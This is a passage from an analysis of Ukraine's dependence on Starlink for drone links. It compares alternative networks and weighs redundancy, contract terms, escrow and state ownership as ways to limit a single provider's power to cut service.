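| Starlink, for comparison | Over 11,000 | 1.16 kg, $300–500 | Up to 200 Mbit/s, about 10 at a crowded front | Good | Now | SpaceX, US government |
| OneWeb | Over 600 | 9 kg, up to $10,000 | Network total about a tenth of Starlink's | Boats and perhaps large drones | Now | Eutelsat, or governments with power over it |
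| Amazon Leo | Over 400 | 1 kg, price unclear | Up to 100 Mbit/s on the smallest terminal | Promising but untested | No date announced | Amazon, US government |
| IRIS² | None of 348 | Not yet public | Not yet public | Intended | 2029 at the earliest | EU and its operators |
| National geostationary satellites | A few per country | Large dish | Slow uploads | Poor because of delay | Partly now | The government that owns them |
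| Ukraine's own low-orbit plans | One test satellite | Not yet public | Not yet public | Intended | No firm date | Ukraine and its partners |
| Relay drones and balloons | None needed | Small radio | Depends on distance | Good within line of sight | Now | The army; the enemy can jam or shoot down the relay |
| Mesh radio | None needed | Small radio | Falls with each relay | Fair | Now | The army; the enemy can jam it |
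| Fibre-optic cable | None needed | Spool on the drone | High | Good at short range | Now | The army; the cable can snap |

### Either link or both

Senator Blumenthal wrote to Hegseth in October 2026 that the events in Ukraine showed how "a single point of control" could work against the forces that depend on it. A second network removes that single point only if a drone can fly on either network alone, because both owners would then have to refuse service to stop a strike. If the drone needs both networks, Ukraine depends on two owners instead of one, and either can stop the strike.

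Suppose each of two companies has a 10% chance of refusing a given mission, for unrelated reasons. With one company's network, the mission fails 10% of the time. If either network is enough, the mission fails 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. If the drone needs both, the mission fails 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, of the time.

The 1% figure holds only if the companies refuse missions for unrelated reasons. If the White House instead blocked 5% of missions with an order binding every American company, and each company independently refused 5% of the rest, a drone with only Starlink would fail on 9.75% of missions. Adding Amazon Leo would reduce this only to 5.2%, because the order would bind Amazon too. Adding OneWeb would help more, unless the US government could persuade the French government to block the same missions.

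An army can accidentally depend on both networks. If a heavy strike drone flies on OneWeb but its crew finds targets through a light reconnaissance drone on Starlink, either company can stop the attack. The same is true if the strike drone uses OneWeb and its pilot connects through Starlink from a basement. The second problem is easy to avoid because the basement has room for a dish for each network.

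Splitting a unit's drones between two networks protects them less than putting terminals for both networks on every drone. If half the drones use Starlink and half use OneWeb, each company can still bring down half of them in mid-flight. The unit can continue the campaign with the other half, but the strikes by crews that lost their link will have failed.

Even a slow backup network would preserve some human control, because a commander could still call off an attack after the main link fails. But the pilot might have to judge the target from a poorer picture, especially if thousands of users moved to OneWeb at once. A backup would also weaken the provider veto as a check on armies, because a company that objected to a strike could no longer stop it alone.

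### Contracts and ownership

Ukraine could also keep using Starlink and seek a stricter contract with SpaceX. Averre writes that OneWeb already offers bandwidth guarantees. But a guarantee of only bandwidth or hours of service would not have covered the October cap, because stationary terminals kept working. A useful clause would specify how fast and where a terminal can move without losing service, for example at 400 km/h anywhere inside Ukraine's recognised borders.

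Refunds would be a weak deterrent. Poland pays about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service, so the refund for a ten-day outage would be about $1.4 million. That amount is negligible for SpaceX, and Ukraine could lose more than that in drones. The guarantee would need a much larger penalty and a court or arbitrator that could act within days.

A notice period could work better. A company could still withdraw from a war it objects to, but users would have time to prepare before losing service. If Eutelsat can deliver thousands of terminals within weeks, a month's notice would give many command posts time to move to OneWeb. Small drones would have no other network to switch to. Starlink's ordinary terms include a month's notice of some changes, but that did not help Ukraine in October.

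Escrow is a more ambitious option. Software customers sometimes pay a third party to hold the source code and release it if the supplier fails. For a satellite link, the third party would hold the authority to change Ukraine's settings, so SpaceX would need its approval for a new speed cap or geofence. Nobody appears to have tried this with a military satellite service, though the February whitelist is loosely similar because Ukraine keeps the list and SpaceX applies it. SpaceX would still run the satellites and could ignore the third party in a crisis. The arrangement would at least leave a record of who had asked for the change, the kind of record senators were still trying to obtain in November.

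Governments have tried ownership much more often. Via Satellite reports that France became the largest stakeholder in OneWeb after investing €526 million in its next generation, and governments own or direct many military satellites. Fallacher described it as a safeguard that Eutelsat's board, not its chief executive alone, would decide whether to cut off a country. A board is less likely than one person to act on a sudden fear, but it is also slower to decide, and the crews off Sevastopol in 2022 had at most an hour and a half to get coverage switched on.

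A state owner can also fear escalation. Chancellor Olaf Scholz refused to give Ukraine Germany's Taurus cruise missiles, partly because he worried that Germany would be drawn into the war. A German or French government with the same worry could refuse to carry a strike drone's signal.

A government that pays for Ukraine's Starlink service gains some power over both SpaceX and Ukraine. In August 2026 Polish foreign minister Radosław Sikorski told Musk to stop discriminating against Polish Starlink users or Poland might reconsider the $50 million a year it spends on Ukraine's service (Meduza's *Poland’s foreign minister just threatened to defund Ukraine’s Starlink lifeline* (2026)). If Poland had stopped paying and nobody else had taken over the payments, SpaceX could have disconnected Ukrainian soldiers because of a dispute about customers in Poland.

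*Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) describes militaries as scrambling for alternatives by December. According to Militarnyi, the Starshield contract ends in April 2027. That is before ICEYE and Nokia expect to launch their first satellites, and at least a year and a half before the first IRIS² launch. So Ukraine and Germany will probably have to negotiate its renewal while the fast drones still have no other satellite network to use.
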